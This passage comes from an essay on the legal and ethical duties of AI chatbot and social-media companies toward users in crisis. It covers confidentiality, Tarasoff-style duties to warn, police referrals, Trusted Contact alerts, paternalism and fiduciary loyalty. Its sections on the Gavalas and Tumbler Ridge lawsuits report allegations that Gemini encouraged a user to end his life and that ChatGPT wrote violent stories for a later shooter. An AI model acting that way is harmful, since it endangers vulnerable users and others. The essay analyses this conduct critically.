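The majority's point about evidence is also weaker here. People confide in chatbots every day without a privilege, and 11 of the 21 participants took no precautions. A new privilege would therefore deprive the courts of evidence that already exists, including transcripts that families need when they sue over a chatbot's part in a suicide. Giving the privilege to users alone and letting a dead user's estate waive it could solve some of this problem. Some users also speak freely only because they wrongly believe the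 law protects them, and that mistake is a poor reason to leave them unprotected.

A more serious weakness is that a privilege would keep conversations out of court without restricting what the company does with them. OpenAI could continue to read and train on them. When Altman spoke, OpenAI was resisting the order to preserve deleted conversations, so it also had a business reason to want a privilege.

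I think a narrower privilege would be better. One of Kwesi and colleagues' participants proposed a "support mode" that would offer confidentiality and let people delete the conversation afterwards. Legislators could attach a privilege to such a mode, provided that the company restricts staff access to the conversations, uses them for nothing else, and keeps no label based on them. The company would then have to accept some of a therapist's duties before its users got the privilege. This would not help Ruth, who was only writing to her friends.

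## Telling relatives or the police about a user in crisis

The best-known limit on a therapist's confidentiality is the duty to protect, a legal duty to take reasonable steps when a patient seriously threatens another person. If a company that infers users' mental states should keep that information confidential, as a therapist does, perhaps it should sometimes have to disclose it too.

### Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California

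The duty comes from a killing in Berkeley, California, in 1969. Prosenjit Poddar, a psychiatric outpatient at a University of California hospital, told the clinicians treating him that he meant to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. They decided he needed to be confined, and they alerted the campus police. The police questioned him, found him rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Poddar did not return to therapy, and about two months later he killed her.

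Her parents sued. American law does not ordinarily require anyone to control another person or to warn that person's possible victims. The California Supreme Court made an exception for someone who has a special relationship with the dangerous person, as a therapist has with a patient. In 1974 it described a duty to warn, but it reheard the case and in 1976 replaced this with a broader duty to use reasonable care to protect the victim. The duty arises once therapists determine, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to a reasonably identifiable victim (Lior, 2026, *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*). The court found that the police, who had questioned Poddar in person, owed Tarasoff no such duty because they had no special relationship with either of them.

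One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, predicted that patients would stop confiding in therapists and that therapists would have more people locked up to protect themselves from lawsuits.

California put the duty into a statute in 1985. Since a 2013 amendment, therapists there can satisfy it by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that have adopted neither rule.

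*Tarasoff* would not apply to Ruth, who has threatened nobody. In 1978 a California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not told a young woman's parents that she was suicidal. Psychiatrists must still take reasonable care to keep a suicidal patient safe. They may call a relative where the law permits it, but the decision is largely a matter for their judgement.

### Lior's argument for a duty on AI companies

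Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that a similar duty might be easier to justify for AI companies than it was for therapists. The main drawback of the *Tarasoff* rule is that a therapist who warns a victim breaks a patient's confidence. AI companies have promised their users much less confidentiality, so a warning breaks a weaker promise. Lior calls this a rare case in which lax privacy rules could support a broader duty to protect people.

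The duty would at first cover only conversations that a company's software has already flagged. Lior expects companies to respond by making conversations inaccessible unless a classifier flags them. The duty would also let courts treat these cases as ordinary negligence and ask what the company knew and what it did about it, without having to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product.

Lior's argument answers an objection to the duty but gives no reason to impose it. It also measures the harm of disclosure by what the company promised, but users may have relied on more than the company's promises. A third of the chatbot users whom Kwesi and colleagues interviewed wrongly believed that health privacy rules protected them, and they would feel just as betrayed by disclosure as a patient would. Lior's argument would also be weaker if legislators gave chatbot conversations stronger protection,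 as Altman wants.

A duty has to be based on the company's relationship with the user. A therapist who knows that someone will get hurt has to warn that person. In Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo wonders whether the same might be appropriate "to the extent that someone is substituting chat for a therapist". This could cover many people who confide in ChatGPT, but it would not cover Ruth's social network.

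Lior acknowledges that even trained psychotherapists predict violence poorly, and that a company's reviewers are unlikely to do better. Lior also acknowledges that content reviewers have no profession that sets a standard for them, whereas the court in *Tarasoff* could compare a therapist with other competent therapists.

The victim in *Tarasoff* was also easy to identify, but someone who talks to a chatbot about violence often names no target. Courts since *Tarasoff* have disagreed about how specifically a threat must identify a victim. If the company has nobody to warn, it can only tell the police, so the duty to protect a victim becomes a duty to report users.

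An AI company may have a billion users, far more than a therapist has patients, and when the danger is rare, most flags are false. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages. Lior adds that a broad duty might encourage companies to watch their users more closely and allow governments to misuse the data those companies collect.

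Finally, a company might avoid the duty by not monitoring anyone. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness. American companies must report child sexual abuse material when they find it, but they do not have to search for it. Many search anyway, which gives some reason for optimism. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026. However, software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database, a method that cannot show whether a threat is sincere.

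### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school, and finally herself. OpenAI had suspended her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. Van Dort (2026), in *Closing the Reporting Gap*, reports that the company's software had flagged what she wrote about gun violence, and that about a dozen employees had reviewed it but did not tell the police.

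O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. In June 2025 the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would now report the suspended account. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* reports that in April Altman said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement".

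OpenAI may have been right that no attack was imminent in June. But an imminence rule suits therapists better than it suits a company that responds by closing accounts. A therapist who is worried about a patient, but not enough to call the police, can see the patient again the next week. OpenAI closed the account it was worried about and did not notice the user's other account. It is also uncertain whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack, since the police in Berkeley spoke to Poddar before he killed Tarasoff.

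British Columbia sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province alleges that OpenAI's safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, says OpenAI has refused to share the attacker's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

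Survivors have also sued. Thirty new plaintiffs brought the number of claims to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. A 90-page complaint describes the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT and alleges that it wrote violent stories for her, according to Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter*. If it did, OpenAI could argue that its reviewers were judging fiction, which is hard to tell from a plan. The plaintiffs could answer that OpenAI's own product produced the warning signs. These claims are all still allegations.

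In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposes making companies report more users. He warns that a low threshold could expose users to police investigations or worse, and would presumably extend to emails, text messages and stored documents too. He would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and would require companies to publish their criteria and yearly totals of disclosures to the authorities. The worry about low thresholds is well founded, but a company can follow its own process and still have set the threshold in the wrong place. Publishing the criteria would at least let others challenge the threshold before a disaster.

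### Gavalas v. Google

On 4 March 2026 a father sued Google over the suicide of his son, Jonathan Gavalas. The complaint, which Lior summarises, describes a romantic relationship between Gavalas and Google's chatbot, Gemini, and alleges that Gemini encouraged him to end his life so that the two could "be together". It also alleges that the account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content and that Google never restricted it, even after Gavalas uploaded photographs of knives and a video of himself crying.

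Lior thinks that so many flags could support a claim that Google had a duty to protect Gavalas. Much depends on whether anyone at Google read them. OpenAI's employees had discussed Van Rootselaar's account, so the company clearly knew about it. If no employee saw the flags on Gavalas's account, a court would have to decide whether Google should have known. A clinic that ran 38 tests on a patient and never looked at the results would have trouble claiming ignorance, although a "sensitive content" flag may be a much vaguer signal than a medical test.

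The case also differs from *Tarasoff* because the person in danger was the user himself, so Google had no separate victim to warn. Lior suggests that Google could have restricted the user's access or alerted the authorities, and that adults might name an emergency contact when they start using a chatbot. OpenAI introduced a similar option less than three weeks after Lior's article appeared.

### What OpenAI now reports to the police

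OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out the company's current rule. Trained staff review flagged conversations in context, and the more serious cases get a deeper investigation, with help from mental health experts on difficult ones. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", even if the user has not mentioned a target, method or time. In this respect, OpenAI's voluntary rule goes further than *Tarasoff*, which requires an identifiable victim.

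The rule does not cover suicide. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. It made an exception for minors the following month, when Altman wrote that the company would try to reach a suicidal teenager's parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Facebook, by contrast, has asked emergency services to check on suicidal adults since 2017.

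A US federal statute lets communications providers give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but it does not require them to. Similarly, 17 states permit therapists to give a warning but do not require it.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is roughly one for every five million weekly users. For comparison, governments sent OpenAI 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of the year. The company said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many led to an arrest or how many concerned people who turned out to be harmless.

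One of OpenAI's two examples was a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian government. The police held him for 54 days, until 13 August, so they must have arrested him in June, before the quarter OpenAI was describing. He now wears an electronic bracelet and may not go near his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators would struggle to tell whether he or ChatGPT had introduced the idea of violence. A psychologist who warned the police could at least be questioned about the rest of the conversation.

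OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including any particular figures. The most useful figure would be the share of referrals that proved mistaken.

### Samaritans Radar and Trusted Contact

Companies can also alert relatives or friends, who are less frightening than the police but may gossip, panic or be a cause of the crisis. Samaritans Radar, a short-lived Twitter app from the charity Samaritans, alerted people the user already knew. Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in May 2026, does too, but the two differ greatly in how they treat the user.

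| | Samaritans Radar (2014) | Trusted Contact (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the recipient | The recipient, by signing up | The user |
| Whether the recipient accepted a role | No role beyond receiving alerts | Yes, within a week of an invitation |
| What the user heard beforehand | Nothing | A warning that the contact may be told |
| Who checked the software's flag | Nobody | Trained reviewers |
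| What the recipient received | An email about the user's post | A short notice without any of the conversation |

In *Social Media Suicide Watch Privacy vs. Beneficence*, Prothro objects that Samaritans Radar alerted the wrong people and bypassed the person in distress. There was no particular reason to trust followers. Prothro cites Conrad Roy, an American teenager whose girlfriend urged him to kill himself after he told her he was suicidal. People who post in public expect readers to come across their words by chance, whereas an alert picks out a person's worst moment and sends it to followers. The charity could reply that the posts were public and any follower could read them, but that would overlook this difference.

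Prothro proposes that the software contact the user first. It could offer to connect them with a helpline, the emergency services or a person of their choice, and could share information with a psychiatrist only if the user had agreed. Prothro also wants formal studies to show that such an app reduces suicide attempts before anyone relies on it.

Trusted Contact follows much of this advice. An adult user names one other adult, who has to accept. If the software detects that the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with the contact. A small team then reviews the case, ideally in under an hour, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a brief message saying that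 suicide came up and encouraging them to check in.

If Ruth used ChatGPT and named her sister as her contact, she would have chosen who would be told, known roughly what the message would say, and been free to remove her sister at any time. This is much closer to consent in a clinic than accepting terms of service is, though she would not have agreed to everything that could follow.

She would not have chosen to have ChatGPT look for signs of suicide, because it responds to them whether or not a user names a contact. She would know little about the threshold, since "serious safety concern" could mean many things and OpenAI does not publish an error rate. She might not know whether she could still stop the notice after the warning. OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* explains that users can manage the contact in their settings, but not whether removing the contact during the review cancels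 the notice.

Ruth also would not have agreed to a visit from the police, but her sister might send them. OpenAI's sample message tells the contact to call the local emergency services if they are worried about immediate safety. A frightened sister who knows only that suicide came up may well call. Withholding the transcript protects Ruth's privacy but makes it harder for her sister to judge the danger. A psychologist who phoned her sister could answer questions. OpenAI could add to its message a sentence or two that Ruth had written when she set up the feature, such as "call me first, and come round if I don't answer".

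Ruth gave OpenAI her sister's email address and perhaps her phone number, and her sister consented afterwards, when OpenAI asked her. OpenAI tells contacts that they are not responsible for keeping the user safe, but Ruth's sister might find that hard to believe if she slept through the message.

The design's main weakness is that it reaches only people who can think of someone to name. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts, but had not told her therapist, parents or best friend. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, has pointed out that human therapists work under rules that limit confidentiality when a life is at risk. Nobody can know whether Rottenberg would have named anyone. She may have confided in ChatGPT because it told nobody. An alert sent against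 her wishes might have saved her, but it might equally have led other people in her position to hide their suicidal thoughts from the chatbot too.

Parental alerts, which also go through human review, give the person in distress even less say, though the parent does not see the conversation. The alerts are reasonable for most families, since parents are responsible for their children and can take them to a doctor. They are riskier for a teenager whose distress comes from a violent father, or from parents who would throw him out for being gay. A therapist would find out about the family before calling the parents, and could turn to another adult instead. A company could let teenagers name a second adult, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to be alerted when telling a parent would be dangerous.

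### Whether anyone may override a wish to die

All of these systems are built on the assumption that stopping a suicide is good for the person. Halsband and Heinrichs defend a version of this assumption. Following Beauchamp and Childress, they define paternalism as intentionally overriding someone's preferences or actions for that person's benefit. They argue that many suicide attempts result from illness that itself restricts the person's autonomy, so an intervention need not override a free choice.

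Even so, they accept an intervention only if there is no morally better alternative and it restricts autonomy as little as possible. They think software could probably meet the first condition, because it reaches people who never tell a doctor that they are suicidal. But they would want to compare its accuracy with that of established questionnaires and check that it does not work much worse for minorities.

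To meet the condition of least restriction, they suggest keeping strict confidentiality and having users explicitly accept, in the terms and conditions, that Facebook may call the emergency services. This would be a weak protection, as most consent through terms of service is. The condition itself is more useful. If a private message would be enough to help Ruth, the company may not call her sister, and if her sister could help, it may not call the police.

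In *Suicide, Social Media, and Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Kennedy and Erick Jose Ramirez reject what they call the "Orthodox View", which holds that suicidal wishes come from mental illness, that illness makes people irrational, and that others may therefore intervene. They distinguish suicides meant to escape a life that has become worse than death, suicides meant to help or hurt other people, and a few that express a person's autonomy or ultimate values. Someone with a terminal disease who asks a doctor for help to die may be acting rationally, even if they also meet the criteria for depression.

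On their account, a wish to die is rational if the person can give reasons that others find intelligible, though not necessarily convincing. They contrast this with a woman who took the spots on her arms as evidence that someone was drawing her blood while she slept. When an interviewer told her that they were freckles and that he had them too, she agreed that they looked similar but kept her belief. Judging whether a post expresses a rational wish to die would require knowing whether the person is lucid and realistic about their life, whether their reasons are intelligible, and whether the wish fits their values.

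Facebook decided for privacy reasons to analyse the content of posts without adding information about the individual user. Kennedy and Ramirez point out that this makes it impossible to tell whether a post fits the person's values. Protecting privacy in this way therefore makes the software less able to respect users' autonomy.

Kennedy and Ramirez also find moral judgements at every step of building the software, from defining suicide risk to deciding what happens after a flag. A company that uses the system worldwide imposes one culture's view of suicide on all its users. They cite a study in which South Korean students tended to think that suicide can be predicted but that people have no right to prevent it. Views also differ within countries. In California, 76 percent of non-Hispanic white respondents supported physician-assisted death, compared with 60 percent of African Americans.

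The argument from culture needs some caution because its source for the claim that suicide is acceptable in Japan dates from 2002. Japan passed a law on suicide prevention in 2006, and its annual number of suicides fell from more than 34,000 in 2003 to about 20,000 in 2019. Its government spends money on preventing suicide, with public support, so it evidently does not regard suicide as simply a matter of honour.

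Their central claim still holds, because some wishes to die are surely rational. But they do not show how common such wishes are among the people whom software flags. Their conclusion also gets less support than they suppose from the countries that allow assisted dying, which typically require doctors to assess the patient and confirm that the wish is settled. That requirement supports asking questions before anyone dies rather than leaving the person alone.

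A defender of intervention needs only to be unsure whether a suicidal person is rational, not to assume that all suicidal people are irrational. John Stuart Mill, who opposed most paternalism, thought that anyone could hold back a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there was no time to warn him. The philosopher Joel Feinberg extended the idea to brief interference that aims to find out whether a dangerous choice is voluntary. On this view, a company may interrupt Ruth long enough to find out what she wants, without first deciding that she is ill.

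Delay also does less harm than death, because someone with a settled and rational wish to die still has it after a conversation. In 2002 David Owens and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of people who had gone to hospital after harming themselves. After more than nine years, about 7 percent had died by suicide. This suggests that a crisis often passes, though it doesn't show that the other 93 percent changed their minds, since many of them had not intended to die.

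Kennedy and Ramirez reject the reply that it is better to be safe than sorry, arguing that when a nudge's designers and the people it affects have conflicting interests, the nudge has to be transparent and open to monitoring, and these systems are neither. That is a good reason to make companies publish their methods and results, but it hardly counts against showing someone a helpline number, which they can ignore. Switching the software off would also express a view about suicide. The objection is much stronger when a company sends someone to the user's door, because the user can no longer decline.

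### Police welfare checks

In a police welfare check, officers visit someone a caller believes is in danger. Officers are available day and night, can often enter a home in an emergency, and can call an ambulance. For someone who lives alone and has already harmed themselves, they may be the only people who can arrive in time. According to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, a Facebook employee in Texas alerted police in Maharashtra, India, in 2018 to a 21-year-old man who had posted a suicide note, and officers reportedly went to his home.

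Help can also come too late when people do notice. In 2020 Ronnie McNutt died during a Facebook livestream. Kennedy and Ramirez recount that his friend John Steen had repeatedly reported the video to Facebook without success and had then called the local authorities. Facebook already had a clear report from someone who knew McNutt, so it did not need better software to find him.

Prothro calls alerting trusted people or the emergency services one of the most effective ways to save lives. The best evidence for this concerns the care that may follow a visit rather than the visit itself. In a 2018 study of emergency-department patients by Barbara Stanley and colleagues, 3 percent of those who received a written safety plan and follow-up phone calls showed suicidal behaviour within six months, compared with 5.3 percent of those who received the usual care. A user doesn't receive a plan or follow-up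 calls if an officer only asks at the door whether they are all right.

Some welfare checks end in violence, and Marks describes several cases in which police used lethal force after someone requested a check because of a social media post. Joshua Skorburg and Phoebe Friesen report that between 2015 and early August 2020, police in the United States killed 1,362 people who were experiencing mental health problems, or 23 percent of everyone they killed in that period. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* quotes this count as a criticism of Facebook's programme. The count includes all kinds of encounters, among them armed robberies and arrests, so it does not give the risk of a welfare check. Calculating that risk would require knowing how many checks the police carried out and how many turned violent.

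Reporting a user can also cause less visible harms. Halsband and Heinrichs mention a woman whom Facebook reported in 2018. A police officer made her undergo a mental health examination although she repeatedly said that she did not intend to harm herself. She may have been telling the truth, but suicidal people sometimes hide their intentions, and a police officer is poorly placed to tell the difference. In countries where attempted suicide is a crime, a company that calls for help may expose the user to prosecution. Even a peaceful police visit can frighten people, alert the neighbours and leave a police record.

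Crisis lines show that most emergencies do not need the police. The American national suicide prevention line says that fewer than 2 percent of its calls lead to contact with emergency services. Its counsellors talk to the caller first and can often agree on a plan. Even so, when the line's administrator recommended in 2020 that the government let it locate all callers precisely, the disability advocate Leah Harris warned that this would entrench coercion. A platform should be slower to send the police than a crisis line is, because someone whom Facebook's software flags has not asked for help, as a caller has, or spoken to a counsellor.

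Some cities can send responders other than police. Since 2020, Denver has sent a clinician and a paramedic to certain mental health calls. A platform that reports a user could ask for such a team wherever one exists. Emergency services keep individual outcomes confidential, but they could tell the platform once a year, without names, how many of the checks it requested found someone in danger, how many found nobody who needed help, and how many ended with someone hurt.

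## The platform's business interest and the user's interest

A company that sends help to Ruth may want her to be safe, but it may also worry about bad press or lawsuits. Her psychologist could have mixed motives too. A duty of loyalty allows mixed motives but limits what either of them may do with the knowledge that she is low.

### Four uses of one inference

Suppose the network's software correctly infers at two in the morning that Ruth is feeling low. The company could show her a helpline number, rearrange her feed to keep her online, sell an advertiser the chance to reach her, or keep a record that it warned her, in case her family sues.

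Showing the helpline number costs the company very little and makes it look responsible. This use is consistent with loyalty to the user, because a friend with no business interest might give Ruth the same number. A loyal company would also want to know whether anyone calls the number.

The feed can exploit Ruth's mood without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose the software ranks posts by how long it predicts they will keep her online: one more minute for a friend's holiday photographs and nine for a series of sad videos. It will show her the videos first. If it has learned that people who write at night watch such videos for longer, it is using her low mood even if it never stores the words "possible depression". Deleting such a label would not change this. The company would have to change how the software ranks posts, for example by not counting minutes after midnight.

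Time spent online is a poor measure of benefit, so even if Ruth watches because she wants to, as the company could argue, she may not be better off. In an experiment published in 2020, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. This freed about an hour a day, and the users reported slightly better well-being (0.09 standard deviations). The effect was small, and some people who are awake at two in the morning may have no better source of company than the feed, so a loyal company would have to find out how its users felt the next day.

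Advertisements vary more in how much harm they might do. One for a bedside lamp would probably do Ruth no harm, while one for an online casino, timed for when she feels hopeless, might do a lot, and her psychologist could not sell advertising space for either.

A record of the warning does nothing for Ruth, but it need not hurt her. Psychologists also keep notes that protect them in court, and few patients mind. The problem arises when the company decides whom to flag out of fear of lawsuits. In the earlier example of a million users, moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds 120 more suicidal people and wrongly flags 39,940 more users. Suppose a missed suicide costs the company $10,000 on average, because few families sue, and handling a flag costs $1. The lower threshold then saves $1.2 million and costs about $40,000. As long as the company doesn't pay for what happens to the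 wrongly flagged users, this calculation is the same whether they see a helpline number or meet a police officer at the door.

Fear of lawsuits can also discourage a company from keeping flags on users' accounts. The 38 flags on Jonathan Gavalas's account are now evidence against Google, and a cautious lawyer might advise a company to keep none.

### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Fiduciaries, such as trustees, usually look after someone else's money or property. In *Information Fiduciaries in the Digital Age* (2014), Yale law professor Jack Balkin applied the idea to personal information. Doctors, lawyers and accountants learn their clients' secrets and may not use them against those clients. Balkin proposed that some online companies should have the same kind of duty, even if their terms of service make no such promise.

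Balkin's reason is a version of the argument from vulnerability, since users know little about these companies and have to trust them. His 2018 paper *Fixing Social Media's Grand Bargain* gives a fuller version, which sets out duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. Care and confidentiality require a company to secure its users' data and to share it only with parties that accept similar duties. If Ruth's network passed her label to a research firm, the firm would owe her the duties the network owed her. Under the duty of loyalty, the company may not seek an advantage at its users' expense and must try to avoid conflicts of interest that would tempt it to do so.

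Balkin thinks a social network owes its users less than a doctor owes patients. "Facebook is not your doctor or lawyer," Balkin writes in the 2018 essay, and its duties should fit its business and what users can reasonably expect. Collecting data and showing targeted advertisements would not in itself breach those duties, although it creates a "perpetual conflict of interest". Balkin would allow targeted advertising but prohibit manipulation. Under this rule, a company manipulates users if it preys on their emotional vulnerabilities and lack of knowledge, benefits itself or its allies, and leaves users worse off.

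The casino advertisement seems to meet all of these conditions, while the lamp advertisement fails the last. The sad videos are harder to judge. Balkin says companies may not use data to addict people, but Ruth would struggle to prove that another hour of videos left her worse off than an hour of lying awake. Under Balkin's theory, the platform may keep its financial interest as long as it doesn't pursue it at Ruth's expense, whereas her psychologist is held to a stricter rule and must avoid such an interest altogether.

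The theory still has one large advantage for Ruth because it does not depend on her consent. Balkin criticises European data protection law for relying heavily on users' permission, when people cannot judge what many small disclosures will reveal together. A fiduciary must act in good faith regardless of its privacy policy. The duties would also cover experiments like Facebook's on emotional contagion, because a company could not expose users to unreasonable risks for its own benefit.

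### Khan and Pozen's objections

The best-known criticism is *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), by Lina Khan and David Pozen. Both were then at Columbia Law School, and Khan later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. They agree with Balkin that the harm dominant platforms do calls for legal intervention, but doubt that fiduciary duties are the right kind.

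Khan and Pozen point out that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders. A less addictive site might be better for users but worse for profits. Khan and Pozen consider four ways to resolve this conflict, which *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, by Tuch, discusses in detail. Directors could put users first, but Khan and Pozen think Delaware corporate law, which governed Facebook, does not allow it. Directors could hope that treating users well pays off in the long run, but companies have not behaved as if they believed this. Legislators could change corporate law, though Balkin had not proposed this. Or the duty to users could give way whenever it seriously threatened profits, but then it would hardly be a fiduciary duty.

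Khan and Pozen's second objection is that the conflict of interest is built into the business model. Summarizing their argument in *Symposium*, they say Facebook has little reason to put users first while advertisers are its only paying customers. A doctor who owns shares in a drug company can end the conflict by selling them, but Facebook's conflict arises whenever anyone opens the feed. Ending it would mean dismantling the kind of advertising that Balkin wants to keep.

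Khan and Pozen also reject the comparison between Facebook and doctors. Doctors need sensitive information to do their work, whereas Facebook supplies access to a communications network and could do so without most of the data it collects. Their point holds even when software labels Ruth depressed, because although the software makes an individual judgement about her health, it doesn't make it on her behalf. She has given up some privacy, as a patient does, but received no treatment in return.

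Their objection about consent is weaker. They say that in traditional fiduciary relationships the beneficiary understands and approves the main terms, while surveys suggest that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users do not know that it classifies their interests and traits. But a baby can be the beneficiary of a trust without understanding it, and people who cannot look after their own interests need a fiduciary most.

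Finally, Khan and Pozen fear that the theory would make legislators complacent about the platforms' size and power. If Congress declared Facebook loyal by law, it might feel less need to break the company up or restrict its advertising.

### Whether loyalty to shareholders rules out loyalty to users

Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, replies that Khan and Pozen confuse a company with its directors. Directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders, but Balkin would impose the new duty on the company. Directors must keep the company within the law even when breaking it, for example by polluting a river, would save money. If the law required loyalty to users, corporate law would therefore require directors to make the company comply.

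Tuch's example is BlackRock, which managed $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020. It often acts as a fiduciary for those customers, although its directors owe loyalty to shareholders.

A later Delaware case shows how little directors have to consider anyone else's interests unless a statute requires it. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its conduct might damage investors' other holdings. The judge, J. Travis Laster, dismissed the claim and held that directors serve stockholders as investors in that particular company. If directors need not protect even their own shareholders' other investments, they are unlikely to protect Ruth at the company's expense unless they are made to.

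Tuch answers the second objection by arguing that a strong temptation to exploit people is often the reason for imposing fiduciary duties. That is right, but the comparison with asset managers has limits. BlackRock's customers pay fees, receive statements and can compare their returns with the market's, whereas Ruth has no way to compare her feed with the one a loyal company would have shown her.

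Balkin answered the critics in 2020. According to the abstract, reproduced in *Fiduciaries* (2020), the theory is "fully consistent" with managers' duties to shareholders but "will transform existing business models". Balkin thus concedes much of Khan and Pozen's second objection, because companies would have to give up some profitable practices. He also wants regulators to inspect companies' algorithms, which would help with the feed that Ruth can't check. He supports reforming competition law alongside the fiduciary duties.

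### Later proposals for a duty of loyalty

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, also law professors, proposed a duty that sounds stricter. In their summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2020), companies would have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data to them, "but only to the extent of their exposure", and could not design products or process data in ways that conflict with those interests. A network that has processed three weeks of Ruth's late-night messages would owe her much more than a weather app that stores the name of her town.

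"Best interests" is a vague standard, and a company could claim that almost anything meets it. *A Concrete Proposal For Data Loyalty*, by Richards, Hartzog and Francis, therefore offers a model statute that combines a broad duty with clearer, specific ones, all aimed at self-dealing. A specific rule against using inferred distress to sell things would help Ruth more than the general principle.

In written answers to the US Senate, Hartzog (2023) applied the idea to language models, arguing that lawmakers should demand more loyalty the more exposed people are to them. Chatbot users often reveal more than Ruth did, so the companies that run chatbots would owe them more loyalty.

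In *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, Serwin, Richards and colleagues argue that directors already have a duty to prevent a company's use of data from exposing it to foreseeable legal trouble. Directors owe this duty to the company, not to users. It could help Ruth if selling her label risked a lawsuit, but it could equally lead the company to keep a better record of its warnings.

None of these proposals has become general American law. In 2018, more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill similar to Balkin's proposal, but it did not pass. William Marks (not Mason Marks, who wrote about suicide prediction) writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the original proposal "never took hold in law". He attributes this to its poor fit with digital platforms rather than to fiduciary thinking itself, and makes a new case for treating AI systems as fiduciaries.

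### Doctors who serve someone else

Medical professionals can also have employers and patients who want different things, a problem known as dual loyalty. In 1949 a doctor at Johns-Manville, an asbestos company, advised that workers whose x-rays showed early asbestosis should not be told as long as they could still work. The company would benefit from their experience while they kept breathing the dust.

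Ethics codes require professionals to say whom they serve. When a third party requests a psychologist's services, standard 3.07 of the American Psychological Association's ethics code requires the psychologist to explain at the outset who the client is, how the information will probably be used and any possible limits on confidentiality. The insurer's doctor discussed earlier has similar duties.

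Such a warning can matter a great deal. In *Estelle v. Smith* (1981), a Texas psychiatrist had examined Ernest Smith to see whether he was fit to stand trial for murder. The psychiatrist then testified at sentencing that Smith would remain dangerous, and the jury sentenced him to death. Nobody had warned Smith that the examination could be used this way. The US Supreme Court held that this violated his rights, and he escaped the death sentence.

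This model fits Ruth's network better than the therapist model does, because advertisers pay the company and she never hired it to look after her. An honest notice might read, "We estimate your mood from your messages. Advertisers pay us, and we may use the estimate to choose what you see." Most users would understand this notice, which may be why companies would be reluctant to publish it.

Disclosure protects a defendant because he can refuse to talk to the examiner or speak to his lawyer first. Ruth can keep things from the software only by keeping them from her friends. The examiner leaves after writing a report, whereas the platform assesses her mood night after night and then decides what she sees next.

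Disclosing a conflict of interest can even make advice worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guesses were too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it.

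| Use of the inference | Therapist's loyalty | Balkin's duty of loyalty | Disclosed dual loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing a helpline number | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Arranging the feed to keep Ruth online | Forbidden | Forbidden if it exploits her mood and leaves her worse off | Permitted if she knows |
| Choosing an advertisement by her mood | Forbidden | Depends mostly on the product | Permitted if she knows |
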